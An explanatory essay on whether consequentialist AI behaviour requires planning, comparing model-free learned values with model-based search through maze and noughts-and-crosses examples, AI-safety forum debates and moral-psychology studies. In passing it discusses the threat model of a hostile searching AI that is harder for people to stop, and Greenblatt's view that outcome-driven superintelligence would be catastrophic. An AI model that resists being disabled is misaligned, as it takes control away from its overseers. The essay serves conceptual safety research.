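# Does consequentialist behaviour require planning? Learned values, tree search and how to tell them apart

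## The question, where it was raised, and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, which may be an animal, a person or a program, learns to choose actions that bring it more reward. The field developed across psychology, neuroscience and computer science, and it offers two broad accounts of how an agent makes good choices. The agent may work out where each action leads when it chooses, or it may have learned from many earlier attempts how good each action tends to be and choose the one that has tended to be best. Writers on AI safety often call an agent "consequentialist" when it chooses actions for the sake of their results. It is disputed whether the word fits only agents that look ahead.

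Two agents, which might be rats or programs steering simulated rats, stand at the entrance of a small maze. The left passage runs through cold water to a room with two dishes, a white one holding ten pellets of food and a black one holding none. The right passage is dry, has two pellets on its floor, and leads to a room where the white dish holds four pellets and the black dish one. The run ends once an agent has eaten from one dish. One agent remembers an accurate map of the maze and its food. It imagines following each route, adds up what it would get, and goes left. The other has no map, but it has run the maze several hundred times and retains a number for each choice. The number for "left" is higher, so it goes left. Both wade through cold water and give up the two pellets on the floor to reach a better dish, and an onlooker could not tell them apart. Do both act for the sake of the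 ten pellets, or does only the one with the map?

### The terms

The entrance and the two rooms are *states*, the situations in which the agent has to choose. Going left and eating from the white dish are *actions*. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action. In the maze, each pellet gives a reward of 1 and the cold water gives −1. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works mainly on brain algorithms, gives the examples of the chess program AlphaZero, which gets +1 for giving checkmate, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for a draw, and of programs that play Atari video games, which often take the game score as their reward.

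Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step that it lies in the future, so that the total it tries to make large is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the route through the water to the white dish is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the best that the dry route offers is 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6. The choice does depend on γ. At 0.5 the two routes tie at 4, and an agent that discounts more heavily than that should go right, however well it can see ahead.

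A *policy*, or decision function, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state; the usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. "Left at the entrance, white dish in either room" is a policy. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the same quantity for a state together with a given first action. If the agent chooses as well as it can after that first action, then in a maze without any chance events

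Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the action, s′ is the state it leads to, and "max" picks the best of the actions a′ available there. Where the run ends, nothing remains to add and the second term is zero. The maze has six Q-values:

| State | Action | Reward | Q-value (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | left | −1 | 8 |
| Entrance | right | 2 | 5.6 |
| Left room | white dish | 10 | 10 |
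| Left room | black dish | 0 | 0 |
| Right room | white dish | 4 | 4 |
| Right room | black dish | 1 | 1 |

Rewards and Q-values can differ even in sign, as they do for the first move to the left. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz draws the same distinction between the intrinsic reward of outcomes and the instrumental expected value of actions. Recent work on decision-making suggests that people may represent both, and she argues that identifying value with either one alone is incomplete. "Value" in the technical sense is a forecast of reward, so it shouldn't be assumed to be what an agent cares about.

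A *model* is what the agent itself uses to predict the next state and reward from a state and action, (s, a) → (s′, r). The map is a model. An agent with a model can lay out the *state tree*, the branching set of situations its actions could lead to from the present one. In the maze, the tree forks at the entrance and again in each room, giving four complete courses of action, worth 8, −1, 5.6 and 2.9. *Search* means generating such courses of action and comparing them before moving.

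The agent without a map got its numbers by *temporal-difference (TD) learning*. After each action it corrects its old estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate, α, sets how far each correction goes. Suppose that α is 0.5, that every estimate starts at zero, and that on its first run the agent happens to go left and eat from the white dish. Its estimate for "left" falls to −0.5, because the agent has met the water and its estimates for the room beyond are still zero. Its estimate for the white dish rises to 5. On a second run by the same route, the target for "left" includes that 5 and becomes −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the estimate for "left" moves from −0.5 to 1.5. It reaches 3.625 after a third run and approaches 8 with more runs. The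 agent does need to try actions with lower estimates sometimes. After the first run "left" looks worse than "right", and an agent that always chose the higher estimate would keep turning right and never return to the ten pellets.

Six numbers fit in a table, but a video game has far too many possible screens for a table to cover. A deep Q-network (DQN) therefore replaces the table with a neural network, which takes recent screens as input and learns to output a Q-value for each available action.

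An agent is *model-free* if it chooses from learned values or a learned policy alone, and *model-based* if it chooses with the help of a model. Some model-free methods, called policy-gradient methods, adjust the policy directly, making actions more or less probable according to the rewards that follow, so the agent need not consult a Q-value when it acts. Critics who doubt that the brain explicitly represents action-values have favoured these methods as models of behaviour. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that this solution is unsatisfying because policy-gradient methods are not value-free. Model-based agents often use learned values too. The ones that most concern Byrnes score candidate plans with a learned value function rather than the reward function, and he points out that the two need not agree. In the maze, such an agent might look one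 step ahead, to the left room, and rely on a previously learned estimate of that room's value instead of looking further.

### The exchange between Cannell and Byrnes

The dispute arose in the comments under a post by Ryan Greenblatt on LessWrong, a discussion site with many posts on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Greenblatt was responding to a set of conversations from late 2021 about how hard alignment is. He divided approaches into deontological ones, which give a system principles about actions, consequentialist ones, which give it goals about outcomes, and ones that restrict what the system can do. He assumed that a superintelligent system with purely outcome-based, long-term goals would cause a catastrophe if people built it with methods like today's. He used "consequentialist" to describe a system's values, not how it computes, so he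 classed chess engines such as AlphaZero and Stockfish as almost certainly purely deontological, although both search through future positions.

Jacob Cannell complained that the AI safety community had invented terms at odds with those of deep learning. He had to dig to find out that "consequentialist agent" mostly maps to "model-based reinforcement-learning agent". He expected powerful AI to be some form of model-based agent, so he thought that giving up on aligning consequentialists meant giving up on aligning powerful AI. Greenblatt agreed that the terms were equivalent for current systems but thought consequentialism was the more general idea. Cannell asked him for a practical example of a consequentialist agent that was not model-based.

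Byrnes started from the ordinary meaning of "consequentialist", roughly choosing actions for their anticipated consequences, and asked how far different algorithms produce such behaviour. He placed them on a scale. At the top are algorithms that estimate consequences exceptionally well, even in situations unlike those of their training, and that select actions only by those estimates. At the bottom he put GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The scale combines the quality of the estimates with their weight in the choice, and an agent could do well on one and badly on the other. In familiar circumstances, a model-free agent with a long time horizon does a good deal that looks strategic. On Byrnes's account, it does so because of the likely eventual results, which it has inferred indirectly from experience. He asked "What is a Q-value" if not anticipated consequences. He treated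 explicit planning as a separate notion, something that model-based agents do and model-free ones usually do not. Planning can make an agent more consequentialist by improving its estimates across a wider variety of circumstances. He added that he could be wrong about how people use these terms.

Cannell replied that choosing by anticipated consequences is a plain English description of how model-based reinforcement learning works, with predictive planning as the anticipation. He was more guarded about model-free agents than his first comment suggested. He thought that a model-free agent could develop an internal planning system, given enough diverse training data and some regularisation (pressure in training towards simpler solutions), because planning may be a compact way of doing well. He doubted that the simpler agents, mainly DeepMind's early Atari players, could do this, since effective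 planning takes a lot of computation and many nested steps. He called them "more deontological" because they seemed to him to develop clever heuristics that work in most situations, without any ability to explicitly evaluate the long-term consequences of a specific action in a novel situation.

The label fits only loosely. The maze agent prefers the left passage entirely because of what followed when it went there, and it would have learned the opposite preference if the dishes had been swapped. Someone who keeps a promise because promises are binding, by contrast, does not do so because keeping promises has brought good results. Cannell's substantive claim, which is about novel situations, does not depend on the label.

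Byrnes replied that the Q-function in a DQN incorporates an estimate of consequences, especially when the discount rate is low (γ close to 1). He granted that model-based methods might be generally better at anticipating consequences, above all in novel circumstances, though neither kind is perfect. He then distinguished implicit plans from explicit ones. In an *implicit plan*, an action that seems good in one state leads to another state where a further action seems good, and the whole chain can include a short-term sacrifice for a longer-term benefit. The maze agent with the table has an implicit plan. It follows its table values through the water and then to the white dish, without representing that sequence as a whole. An agent with tree search has an explicit plan because, at one time step, it already represents what it is going to do at the next step and the one after that.

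Cannell was willing to call the unrolling of TD values a sort of implicit planning, but he denied that it was really consequentialist "in most situations", because it cannot "dynamically explore new relevant expansions of the state tree" as planning can. In the maze, for example, suppose someone puts a third dish, with twelve pellets, in the right-hand room while both agents watch. The agent with the map adds the dish to it, calculates that going right is now worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, and changes course before taking a step. The other agent still has values of 5.6 for "right" and 8 for "left", so it goes left. The new dish won't change its values at the entrance until it has eaten from the dish and the higher value has spread back. The example favours search only if the new dish gets into the model, since a planner with an outdated map would also wade through the water.

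Cannell then described planning another way, as "a dynamic few-shot extension to fast learning/updating the decision function", where few-shot means from a handful of examples. This is in tension with what he had just said. If planning is a quick way of updating a policy, then the planner and the learner differ in when and how fast they update, and it is harder to argue that only one of them deserves the name. Cannell and Byrnes largely agreed about human planning. Byrnes remarked that people make explicit plans, but not one time step at a time. Cannell agreed, except for certain board games, and thought that people mostly jump freely between coarser and finer approximations of space and time.

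### Three questions in one

Cannell and Byrnes disagree partly about what "consequentialist" means. The word could cover any agent whose choices rest on an estimate of their results, wherever the estimate came from, or only an agent that works out the results when it chooses. The choice between these definitions doesn't depend on any fact about the maze, so Cannell and Byrnes could agree on every number in the table and every step either agent takes, and still disagree about which agents are consequentialist.

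One can calculate or measure what search can do that stored values cannot, so this is a different kind of question. The answer depends on how often an agent meets situations that its values do not cover, how good its model is, and how well a network such as a DQN extends its estimates to states it has never visited. It does not settle how to use the word "consequentialist". Someone could think the advantage of search is enormous and still call a DQN consequentialist to a degree, which is roughly the position Byrnes took.

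Whether planning is itself a kind of learning depends on what the agent does with the results. The agent with the map may discard its four totals once it has moved and recalculate them the next day. It may instead store them and use the stored numbers from then on. It has then acquired a table of values without taking another step in the maze, and its later choices will look model-free.

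## Deciding what "consequentialist" is to mean

Cannell and Byrnes each had a definition of "consequentialist" in mind, and other writers on AI safety have at least four more. These definitions are easier to compare when applied to programs that play a very small game. Suppose that three programs play noughts and crosses. The first has a lookup table that lists a move for each position and nothing else. Lomont (2024) claims in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* that 22 entries are enough for perfect play by lookup alone. The second is a Q-network trained on many games with a reward that depends only on the result. Its weights no longer change, and it plays whichever move has the highest Q-value.

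The remaining program uses *minimax*. As a lecture from Pomona College explains, such a program follows each line of play to the end of the game, scores the final positions and passes the scores back up the tree. It takes the highest available score at its own turns and the lowest at its opponent's. This assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply, so the program's forecasts will be too low against a careless opponent.

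Suppose also that someone filled in the table by copying the minimax player's moves, and that the network has learned to make the same moves. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who finds it intuitive that a minimax player is "goal-driven" and a table of this kind is not, although they play identically. It is harder to say whether the network is goal-driven.

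### Anticipation, means-end reasoning and search

Byrnes's criterion, choice by anticipated consequences, puts no condition on how the agent came by its estimates. The network qualifies to a fair degree, because it has an estimate of the result for every legal move and picks the highest. The lookup table doesn't, because it has moves and no estimates. (The maze agent's table holds Q-values, so that agent belongs with the network.)

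Byrnes's criterion gives an awkward result if we delete the maze agent's six numbers and leave only the rule "left at the entrance, white dish in either room". As long as the agent learns nothing more, it will behave exactly as before, but it no longer has any estimate of what its actions lead to. By the criterion, it has become less consequentialist though its behaviour hasn't changed. That would be a serious fault in a test meant to sort agents by behaviour alone. It matters less if the criterion is about what a choice is based on, and the numbers do make a difference as soon as TD learning resumes.

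Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the word more strictly. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained ideas in AI alignment, defines a consequentialist in his sense as something that does means-end reasoning. It forecasts which outcome each policy would lead to, prefers some outcomes to others, and outputs the action that it predicts will lead to the outcome it prefers. Arbital's example is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. Anyone who infers that it would try to improve its own abilities is assuming that it can forecast more paperclips if it does so than if it doesn't. The argument for the criterion is that inferring what an agent will do from what it wants is only safe if the agent can make that connection itself.

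Means-end reasoning can run backwards or forwards. In *backward chaining*, an agent starts from the result it wants and repeatedly asks what would bring it about, until it reaches something it can do now. In the maze, it would go from the white dish to the left room and from there to the left passage. Arbital treats this as one way to solve the problem. A chess program that searches forward through the game tree also counts as a consequentialist, though only within chess. People can connect steps from different domains, for example by playing a chess move to win a tournament, using the prize money to rent a car, and driving it to the supermarket for milk.

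Arbital uses a separate word, "pseudoconsequentialist", for systems that behave in some ways as if they chose actions for their consequences, but have no explicit model or forecasts. For example, a program that has learned to play Pong may be repeating policies that won last time, and a rat that has learned a maze repeats turns that led to food. The class would presumably include both the Q-network and the lookup table, since someone chose the table's moves because they win. That is a drawback, because only the network estimates its prospects.

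Whether a Q-value is a forecast in Arbital's sense depends on what one requires of a forecast. The maze agent's value of 8 for "left" combines what lies down the passage (cold water and ten pellets) with how much the agent gains or loses by each, and the agent cannot separate the two. Means-end reasoning keeps the forecast and the preference separate, so a change in preference alone can change the choice. Devaluation experiments test whether this happens in animals.

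A narrower definition requires search, and Cannell's usage comes close to it. This definition has a practical use if people need to disable a hostile AI system. Some of the heuristics a system learned in training may still work in unfamiliar conditions, but this becomes less likely the more those conditions differ from training. A system that searches can refine or replace its heuristics when circumstances change, so people should expect it to be harder to stop.

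That is a good reason to want to know whether a system searches, but a weaker one for making search part of the definition of "consequentialist". If "consequentialist" means "searches", then consequentialist behaviour requires planning by definition, which rules out Byrnes's question about Q-values from the start. The definition also makes whether a program is a consequentialist depend on when it does its calculation. Noughts and crosses has a small game tree, so a program can run minimax on all of it the night before a match, store the value of every position, and play the next day without searching. Under this definition, the program would be a consequentialist while it ran minimax but not during the match, even though its moves would rest on that same calculation.

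Search alone doesn't make a system consequentialist either, because a planner might generate many plans and rank them by how short they are or how tidy they look. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, lists planning and consequentialism as separate traits in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). In his account, an agent plans if it considers a range of possible sequences of behaviour, and it is consequentialist if it judges them by the value of their outcomes.

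### Caring about outcomes and coping with change

Greenblatt's criterion concerns a system's values, so it allows that a purely deontological system may be able to model consequences without caring about them. His extreme case is an AI that cares only about imitating what it would do if it were a consequentialist. If it imitates well, nobody could distinguish it from a real consequentialist by its behaviour. He keeps the distinction because he expects capable systems with different goals to behave differently once they leave the conditions of their training. The criterion's attraction is that it tracks danger, since two systems may forecast equally well while only one of them has any use for power over the world.

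Greenblatt proposed an experiment to tell the two kinds of system apart, which can be adapted to the maze. Suppose that throughout training the white dish in the left room never holds more than five pellets. The route through the water is then worth at most −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, against 5.6 on the dry side, so a well-trained agent always stays dry. After training, someone adds pellets to the dish, in full view of the entrance. An agent that weighs the penalty for wading against the pellets should wade in once there are eight, since −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. An agent that treats the water as forbidden should stay out however many there are. Wading in would be evidence of the first kind of agent, but staying out would be ambiguous, because an agent whose learned values take no account of visible pellets would stay out too.

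The criterion is hard to apply to the minimax player. It ranks lines of play only by their final positions, which seems consequentialist. Yet Greenblatt put Stockfish on the deontological side, presumably because by "outcome" he meant a state of the wider world that the system tries to bring about, and he did not count a won board as one.

Shah defines goal-directedness without referring to caring. As quoted in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, his definition calls an agent goal-directed if there is some goal from which an observer can predict its behaviour in new circumstances, by working out what would best achieve that goal. The circumstances must be new because one can describe any behaviour after the fact as maximising something. The goal must also be something other than the behaviour itself. Otherwise the definition would include a robot that only twitches, which Shah gives as an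 example of an agent that is not goal-directed. The criterion is useful because people can apply it to systems whose internals they cannot inspect, and because it concerns what they most want to know, which is what the system will do next.

A commenter under the post wrote that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five (which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2) and AlphaZero without its tree search are all model-free but still seem fairly goal-directed. The commenter saw a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-direction. Another example from the discussion is a harder case for the criterion. A program can get out of any maze whose walls are all connected by always following the wall on its right. The rule is built in, and the program has no model, no estimates and no learning. Yet an observer who knows only that its "goal" is to get out can predict that it will succeed in new mazes of this kind.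 The prediction is rough, since the program often takes a longer way than it needs to. But if this counts as goal-direction, then acting towards a goal needn't involve anticipating anything.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. This is a definition of "agent", not "consequentialist", but it expresses one natural idea of acting for the sake of results, which is that the action would be different if the results were. It also suggests a test, which is to change what a system's actions do and see whether its policy changes. The paper derives an algorithm for discovering agents from data from this definition.

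Suppose someone rewires the board so that a mark aimed at the left column lands in the right column, and vice versa. The lookup table gives the same moves as before, and they now lose games. So does the network, as long as its weights are fixed. If its training resumes, it will play badly for a time and then adapt. The minimax player adapts at once if it learns of the new wiring, but an ordinary minimax program has the rules written into it, so it will search thousands of lines of play under the old rules and lose as steadily as the table. By this criterion, a Q-network that is still learning is an agent and a minimax player with fixed rules is not, the opposite of the verdict we get by asking whether each one searches.

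Whether a system passes therefore depends largely on where we draw its boundary and how long we give it. The minimax player passes if the system includes a programmer who notices the losses and edits the rules, but the table also passes if the system includes someone to rewrite it.

### The verdicts

The table gives a verdict on each player under each criterion. The verdicts for the last two criteria follow from their definitions, but neither Shah nor Kenton and colleagues stated those verdicts.

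| What makes an agent consequentialist | Lookup table | Trained Q-network, weights fixed | Minimax player |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chooses by anticipated consequences, more or less (Byrnes) | No | Yes, as far as its estimates are good | Yes, to a high degree |
| It does means-end reasoning (Yudkowsky) | No, "pseudoconsequentialist" | No, "pseudoconsequentialist" | Yes, within the game |
| It searches at the moment of choice | No | No, unless the network has learned to search internally | Yes |
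| It cares about outcomes (Greenblatt) | No | Unclear until it meets unfamiliar situations | Yes if a won board counts as an outcome, no by analogy with Stockfish |
| A goal predicts its behaviour in new circumstances (Shah) | No | In part: perhaps in new positions, not under new rules | Yes, if it has the new rules |
| It would adapt if its actions had other effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No, but yes if it goes on learning | Only if the new effects get into its model |

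The lookup table is not a consequentialist under any of the criteria, and the minimax player is one under nearly all of them, subject to some condition. Most of the disagreement is about the network, the kind of agent Cannell and Byrnes were arguing about.

Byrnes's sense seems the best one for judging a given agent, with search treated as a separate matter. It distinguishes the network from the table, which Arbital's classification does not, and it leaves open whether planning is necessary. It also allows for a planner with a bad model, which anticipates consequences wrongly. The drawback of "to a degree" is that a single position on a scale doesn't show where an agent's estimates hold. They may be very good in the situations it was trained on and very bad just outside them. Anyone who calls a model-free agent consequentialist should therefore state the range of situations in which its estimates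 hold. Greenblatt's sense concerns a separate question and needs another term, such as "outcome-based goals".

### Whether training did the optimising

One objection to this usage is that all the choosing by results took place in training, which kept what led to reward and discarded what didn't. The network's estimates are left over from that process, and the trained agent only carries out the result. On this view the training process, rather than the agent, was the consequentialist. Similarly, a programmer may choose code for its effects and produce a robot that only wiggles its arm, but nobody would attribute the programmer's reasons to the robot.

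Natural selection is the best-known example of a process of this kind. Arbital observes that, to a fair approximation, spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, although natural selection has no mind and no model of the world. The approximation fails when the environment changes. When humans began to use birth control, natural selection did not immediately adjust, because it had selected their genes for effects in an ancestral environment. The Pong player likewise depends on Pong staying the same. This counts in the objection's favour if the question is whether an agent acts for future results, since the network's values reflect the results that its moves used to have.

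The objection needs a boundary between the process that learned and the agent that acts. Engineers can create one for a Q-network by stopping its training. A rat has no such boundary, and neither does the maze agent, which corrects its six numbers after every action. In both cases, the agent itself did the selecting a little earlier. Similarly, someone who decides on Monday to fly to Oxford, and on Friday drives to the airport without thinking about it again, is still driving there to get to Oxford.

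The objection also proves too much, because every planner relies on earlier learning or design. The agent with the map learned the map, and something made it value pellets. A programmer gave the minimax player its rules, scores and search procedure. Many planners also score their candidate plans with learned values. Even the human ability to plan came from natural selection, which, according to Arbital, optimised for reproduction so hard that it eventually produced explicit consequentialists. If relying on earlier selection ruled out acting for the sake of a result, no person would ever have acted that way.

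The network and the planner differ in what can change their choices without more training. Both are fixed rules from positions to moves, since minimax is such a rule too, as the program that stores its results overnight shows. But a planner that can revise its model acts on a new fact at once, as the agent with the map did when the third dish appeared. A new fact changes what a network with fixed weights does only if it shows in the input and training happened to make the network respond to it suitably. So the objection is right that earlier selection settles more of what the network does than of what such a planner does, though the difference is one of degree and varies from one network to another.

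Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, reach a similar position from law and philosophy. They compare model-free agents to System 1 in the popular division of thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, analytical System 2, though they warn that this division is controversial in psychology. They argue that such agents can still intend things. Philosophers have long held that people can act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time. According to the legal theorist Antony Duff, someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition does not require a plan. An agent that receives a reward for a result might count as wanting it, and an agent whose training made an action more probable because it led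 to the result might count as acting on a belief.

Ashton and Franklin concede that this may stretch "belief" too far, since an agent without a model cannot know whether the result is possible from where it stands. They therefore turn to another of Duff's tests, by which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without it. For agents with a value function, they suggest a test based on disappointment. If the agent in the maze gets to the left room and finds the white dish empty, it receives 0 where it expected 10, and the error of −10 is a disappointment. If someone has drained the water, going left brings 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 where it expected 8, and the error of +1 is a pleasant surprise. The test therefore gives the sensible answer that the agent intended to get the pellets and only tolerated the cold.

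A network with fixed weights makes no such comparison, however, so an observer has to make it. Ashton and Franklin accept something like this limit. They conclude that model-free agents may be intentional only when considered together with their training environment, and that explaining what they intend requires a world model that the agents lack. This is a reasonable rule for a court or an engineer who has the training records. But it may not distinguish model-free agents from planners, since an observer also needs to know something about a planner's past to say what the symbols in its model stand for.

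### Is a model-free agent "more deontological"?

Cannell's description of simple model-free agents has some support in moral psychology. Much of the research in that field uses two imaginary cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch, which diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept flipping the switch and condemn pushing the man, although each act kills one person to save five. Psychologists usually explained the difference as a conflict between emotion and reason.

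Cushman (2013) proposed a different division, between model-free learning, which assigns value to actions themselves on the basis of past experience, and model-based learning, which derives value from a causal model of the world. On this account, pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, so the act has acquired a negative value that persists even where it would save five lives, while flipping switches has no such history. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, also linked consequentialism to the model-based system and deontology to the model-free one, and added a Pavlovian system that responds by reflex to rewards and punishments.

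Some experiments support this. Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform pretend harms, such as smacking a baby doll on a table or pointing a fake gun at an experimenter. The participants knew that nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they only watched. Later work found that people who dislike the idea of stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife are more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save several. Dislike of harmful outcomes, such as a footballer's broken leg, did not predict this.

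Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, argues that an aversion is not a moral judgement. In her example, an armed robber bursts into the café that Sam visits every morning. Sam may dread cafés from then on, but he won't think that other people do wrong by drinking coffee in them. Something has to turn dislike into condemnation, and Ayars suggests that it is recognising that the act breaks a rule. She also points out that the stage-knife result is a correlation, and that being strict about a rule against harm might lead people both to condemn the push and to dislike miming a stabbing.

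If the aversion comes from experience, people with different histories should judge differently, but there is little sign that they do. About 90 per cent condemn pushing the man, and children do so from about the age of three. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, so we might expect men to condemn the push more, but a study of 8,778 volunteers found that women condemned it slightly more. It also doesn't seem to matter whether the act is typical of harmful acts. People condemn pushing the man with a long pole just as much, though few can have had bad experiences with that. Cushman could reply that very little experience is enough to create the aversion, but Ayars notes that this would need evidence.

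The remaining concern is about intention. People judge harm more severely when it is a means to an end than when it is a foreseen side effect. Cushman's explanation is that the goal "harm a person" has a worse history than the goal "divert a train". Ayars replies that this is the wrong comparison, because whoever diverts the train also knowingly harms someone. Cushman would need to explain why harming people on purpose should have a worse history than harming them knowingly, when by definition someone gets hurt in both cases. Parents and teachers do punish deliberate harm more than a side effect that was unavoidable and in proportion to the good achieved, but such cases are rare in a child's life. Ayars does not regard any of these concerns as decisive. The first concern matters most for Cannell's phrase, because a Q-network has learned likes and dislikes but nothing that corresponds to recognising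 a rule.

Some later work supports a link between model-free learning and avoiding harm. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people rely more on model-free choice when they learn to avoid harming others than when they learn to avoid harming themselves. But the choices in such experiments, typically between symbols, are nothing like a moral dilemma, as Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) remark in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*. They built a dilemma into their task. Each of their 130 participants imagined working for a railway and had to direct a runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens 125 times. If the wagon went left, it could explode at a reservoir, where about 100 people would fall ill and about two of them would die. If it went right, it would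 enter a closed track where a colleague was working, who might escape. Choosing the reservoir followed the moral rules not to kill, to protect colleagues and to obey the closure sign. Weighing the outcomes favoured the closed track, where at most one person would die.

The wagon went where the participant sent it 70 per cent of the time; otherwise, a system error sent it the other way. These errors distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose someone chooses the reservoir, an error sends the wagon down the closed track, and the colleague escapes. A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the good result and chooses the reservoir again. A model-based learner concludes that the closed track has become safer and that choosing it is the best way to get the wagon there.

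With a learning rate of 0.5, a good outcome worth 1 and all values starting at zero, the model-free value of following the rule rises to 0.5, while the value of weighing costs and benefits stays at 0. In the model-based calculation, the value of the closed track rises to 0.5. Weighing costs and benefits leads there 70 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.35. Following the rule leads there 30 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.15.

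Participants showed both patterns. After the wagon had gone where they sent it, they repeated their choice 90.2 per cent of the time if the outcome was good and 87.0 per cent if it was bad. After a system error the figures were almost identical, at 88.6 and 88.7 per cent, as one would expect if the two kinds of learning had opposite effects. When Tahmasebi and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two, the weight of the model-based part averaged 45 per cent and varied widely between people. The effects are small, since most participants stuck to their choice whatever happened. The experiment also cannot rule out that they learned about tracks or keyboard keys rather than ways of deciding. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) proposes more generally that people learn from results which of the two strategies to use in which situation.

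If that is right, model-free learning is not specially tied to following rules. In the model that Tahmasebi and colleagues fitted, weighing costs and benefits has a stored value that rises after good outcomes, just as the value of following rules does. One person may weigh costs and benefits out of habit, because it has worked before, while another may follow a rule after working out that rules give better results where people often misjudge the consequences. Calling an agent "more deontological" because it is model-free is therefore a guess about what it has learned, based only on how it learned.

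## Working out what learned values already contain

If a Q-value is an estimate of consequences, as Byrnes said, we should be able to say which consequences it takes into account. This is easiest to work out in a smaller maze, where the costly route is on the right. The agent starts at S. Going left takes it to A at no cost, and going right takes it to B at a cost of 1. The only exit from A leads to E, which is worth 4. From B, the agent can go up to C, which is worth 10, or down to D, which is worth nothing. It receives each reward, or pays each cost, on arrival, and the run ends at C, D or E. With γ = 0.9,

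Q(S, Left) = 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

Q(S, Right) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

The Q-learning update carries the 10 back to S. Nothing in this maze happens by chance, so we can set the learning rate to 1, and each estimate then simply becomes its target. Suppose that the agent goes right and then up on its first two runs:

| | Q(S, Right) | Q(B, up) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | 0 | 0 |
| After the first run | −1 | 10 |
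| After the second run | 8 | 10 |

As in the earlier maze, the penalty affects the learned value at S before the reward does. The reward affects it only on the second run, when the target for "right" becomes −1 + 9 = 8. Each run carries the reward's effect back one move, so a reward ten moves away would take ten such runs to affect the first choice.

From then on the agent goes right at S and up at B, accepting a loss of 1 now for a gain of 10 later. This is an implicit plan in Byrnes's sense. The value of 8 at S is already based on going up at B next, because the update used the better of the two values at B.

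### Exact values leave search nothing to add

When actions can have chance results, the exact Q-values satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum is over every possible next state. The star marks the values for an agent that makes the best possible choices afterwards.

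If an agent has these values exactly, it cannot do better than to take the action with the highest value in every state, because Q\*(s, a) is the most total reward it can expect if it starts with a in state s. If it also searches one move ahead from S, it predicts that "right" leads to B with a reward of −1, looks up the best value at B, and gets −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which it already had. The search calculates the right-hand side of the equation, which equals the left. A deeper search repeats the substitution and returns the same number.

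The argument works for any horizon and any number of states, so learned values are not short-sighted in principle. The case for planning has to rest on three other possible problems with them. Learned values are estimates, so they may rank two actions wrongly. Values that were right for the old maze may be wrong after it changes, which was Cannell's point about new branches of the state tree. Learning and storing a value for every state may also take more computation and memory than working out a few values when they are needed.

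### What a Q-value takes for granted

The value of 8 at S depends on the reward function. If C held only 2, going right would be worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. McGill University's lecture slides *Model-Based RL* give one reason to learn a model: rewards may change while the layout of the world stays the same. The 8 also depends on the transitions. If someone rebuilt the maze so that both exits from B led to D, going right would be worth −1.

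The values also depend on the policy the agent will follow afterwards. If it tosses a coin at B instead of always going up, the average reward there is 5. Going right at S is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, less than the 3.6 for going left, so the agent should go left. Finally, the values cover only the states met in training. A table has no entry for a room the agent has never entered. A network gives a number for any input, but the number may mean little if the input is unlike anything in its training.

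Values learned by large networks are less tidy than these. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 tasks, such as making a tool or collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. It learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a policy together with a second network that estimates the value of each state. Naderi and colleagues changed one or two features of a state, kept the rest fixed, and recorded how the estimate changed.

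The player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In 95.61 per cent of cases, the network valued a state with both the diamond and the pickaxe above the same state with only one or neither. It valued a ripe plant above an unripe one, which the player cannot yet eat, in 99.31 per cent of cases. The agent has no memory, but the network used a full inventory as a crude sign of progress, since it usually means that the agent has already collected most of the rewards. Giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the value estimate in both early and late scenes for 89.1 per cent of the pairs tested.

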